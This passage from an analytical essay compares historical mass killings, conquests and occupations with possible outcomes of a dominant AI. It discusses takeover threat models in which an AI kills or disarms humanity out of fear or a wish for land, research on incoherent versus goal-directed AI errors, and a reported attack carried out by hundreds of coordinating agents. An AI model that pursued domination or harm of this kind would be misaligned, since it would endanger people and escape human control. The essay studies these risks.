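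Hägele and colleagues tested models released in 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents but will be less likely to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

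If Hägele and colleagues are right, a deliberate extermination is less likely, because it would take sustained effort towards one goal, but accidents could still kill many people. The July attack is some evidence against their forecast, since hundreds of agents worked on related projects for days. The researchers also found that combining several attempts at a question made a model's errors less incoherent. Something similar may have happened on the message board, where agents tested and rejected some of one another's mistaken theories.

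Neither study shows much about killing. Hägele and colleagues gave their models test questions and programming problems. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

### A biased sample of one species

Most victims of mass killing belonged to one group among many. Some members of these groups escaped abroad and returned as enemies, as Rwanda's Tutsi exiles, Burundi's Hutu refugees and Cambodia's eastern officers did. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign country to flee to, so killing would remove the threat more completely than it did for those governments. But disarmament would also work better, because nobody could rearm abroad, so the lack of a foreign refuge doesn't favour killing over disarmament.

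The killers and their victims were also the same species. The Ottoman government absorbed many Armenian women and children by converting them to Islam, and an AI could not absorb people in this way. But human groups also compete for the same farms, houses and government posts. Goldstein suggests that AIs may not care much about controlling territory, which would remove a common human motive for killing. That seems too hopeful for an AI that wanted to grow, since power stations and computers take up land.

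The cases are also a biased sample, because scholars of mass killing look for crises where mass killing happened. Leaders who killed nearly always said they were afraid, but this means little unless leaders who didn't kill were less afraid. In Harff's data, about 28 percent of internal wars and regime collapses led to genocide or politicide. Suppose, for illustration, that leaders felt gravely threatened in 90 percent of the crises that led to killing and in 80 percent of the others. Of 1,000 crises, 280 would lead to killing, 252 of them with frightened leaders, and 720 would not, 576 of them with frightened leaders. Frightened leaders would then kill in 252 of 828 crises, or about 30 percent, barely above the overall rate of 28 percent. Someone who studied only the 280 killings would find fear in 90 percent of them and might conclude that it was the main cause.

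### Choosing a precedent

Writers have compared AI with many things besides mass killing. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…* lists 55 analogies and describes cases where the choice of analogy significantly affected internet policy. Matthew Barnett's *Against most AI risk analogies* quotes writers who compare AI to an engineered virus, a corporation and a summoned spirit. *Analysis of key AI analogies* warns that relying too much on a single comparison leads to blind spots and overconfidence, because no precedent closely matches AI in every way that matters for governing it.

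Even among cases in which a stronger society met a weaker one, the choice makes a large difference.

| Precedent | What the stronger side mainly wanted | What happened to the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish conquest of Mexico | Tribute and labour | Most people died, chiefly of disease, and the survivors worked for the conquerors |
| British settlement of Australia | Land | Settlers drove Aboriginal people off it and killed many |
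| Portuguese trading posts in Asia | Trade | Most local rulers kept their thrones |
| Allied occupation of Germany and Japan | Safety from another war | The Allies disarmed both countries and then helped them recover |

The weaker side's fate depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. Strength mattered too, since the Portuguese might have taken more of Asia if they had been able to. But anyone who picks one of these precedents for AI is largely guessing at the AI's motive. Someone who expects an AI to need human workers will choose Mexico, while someone who expects it to want land and energy will choose Australia. The killings that Valentino studied fit an AI that fears people, so using them to conclude that an AI would kill out of fear assumes the motive in advance.

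The choice of historical example also affects what people would do about AI. Someone thinking of Australia will want to prevent an AI from ever becoming dominant, because the weaker side there had little that the settlers wanted to trade for. People thinking of the Portuguese may believe that good terms of trade, like those Salib and Goldstein propose, would be enough.
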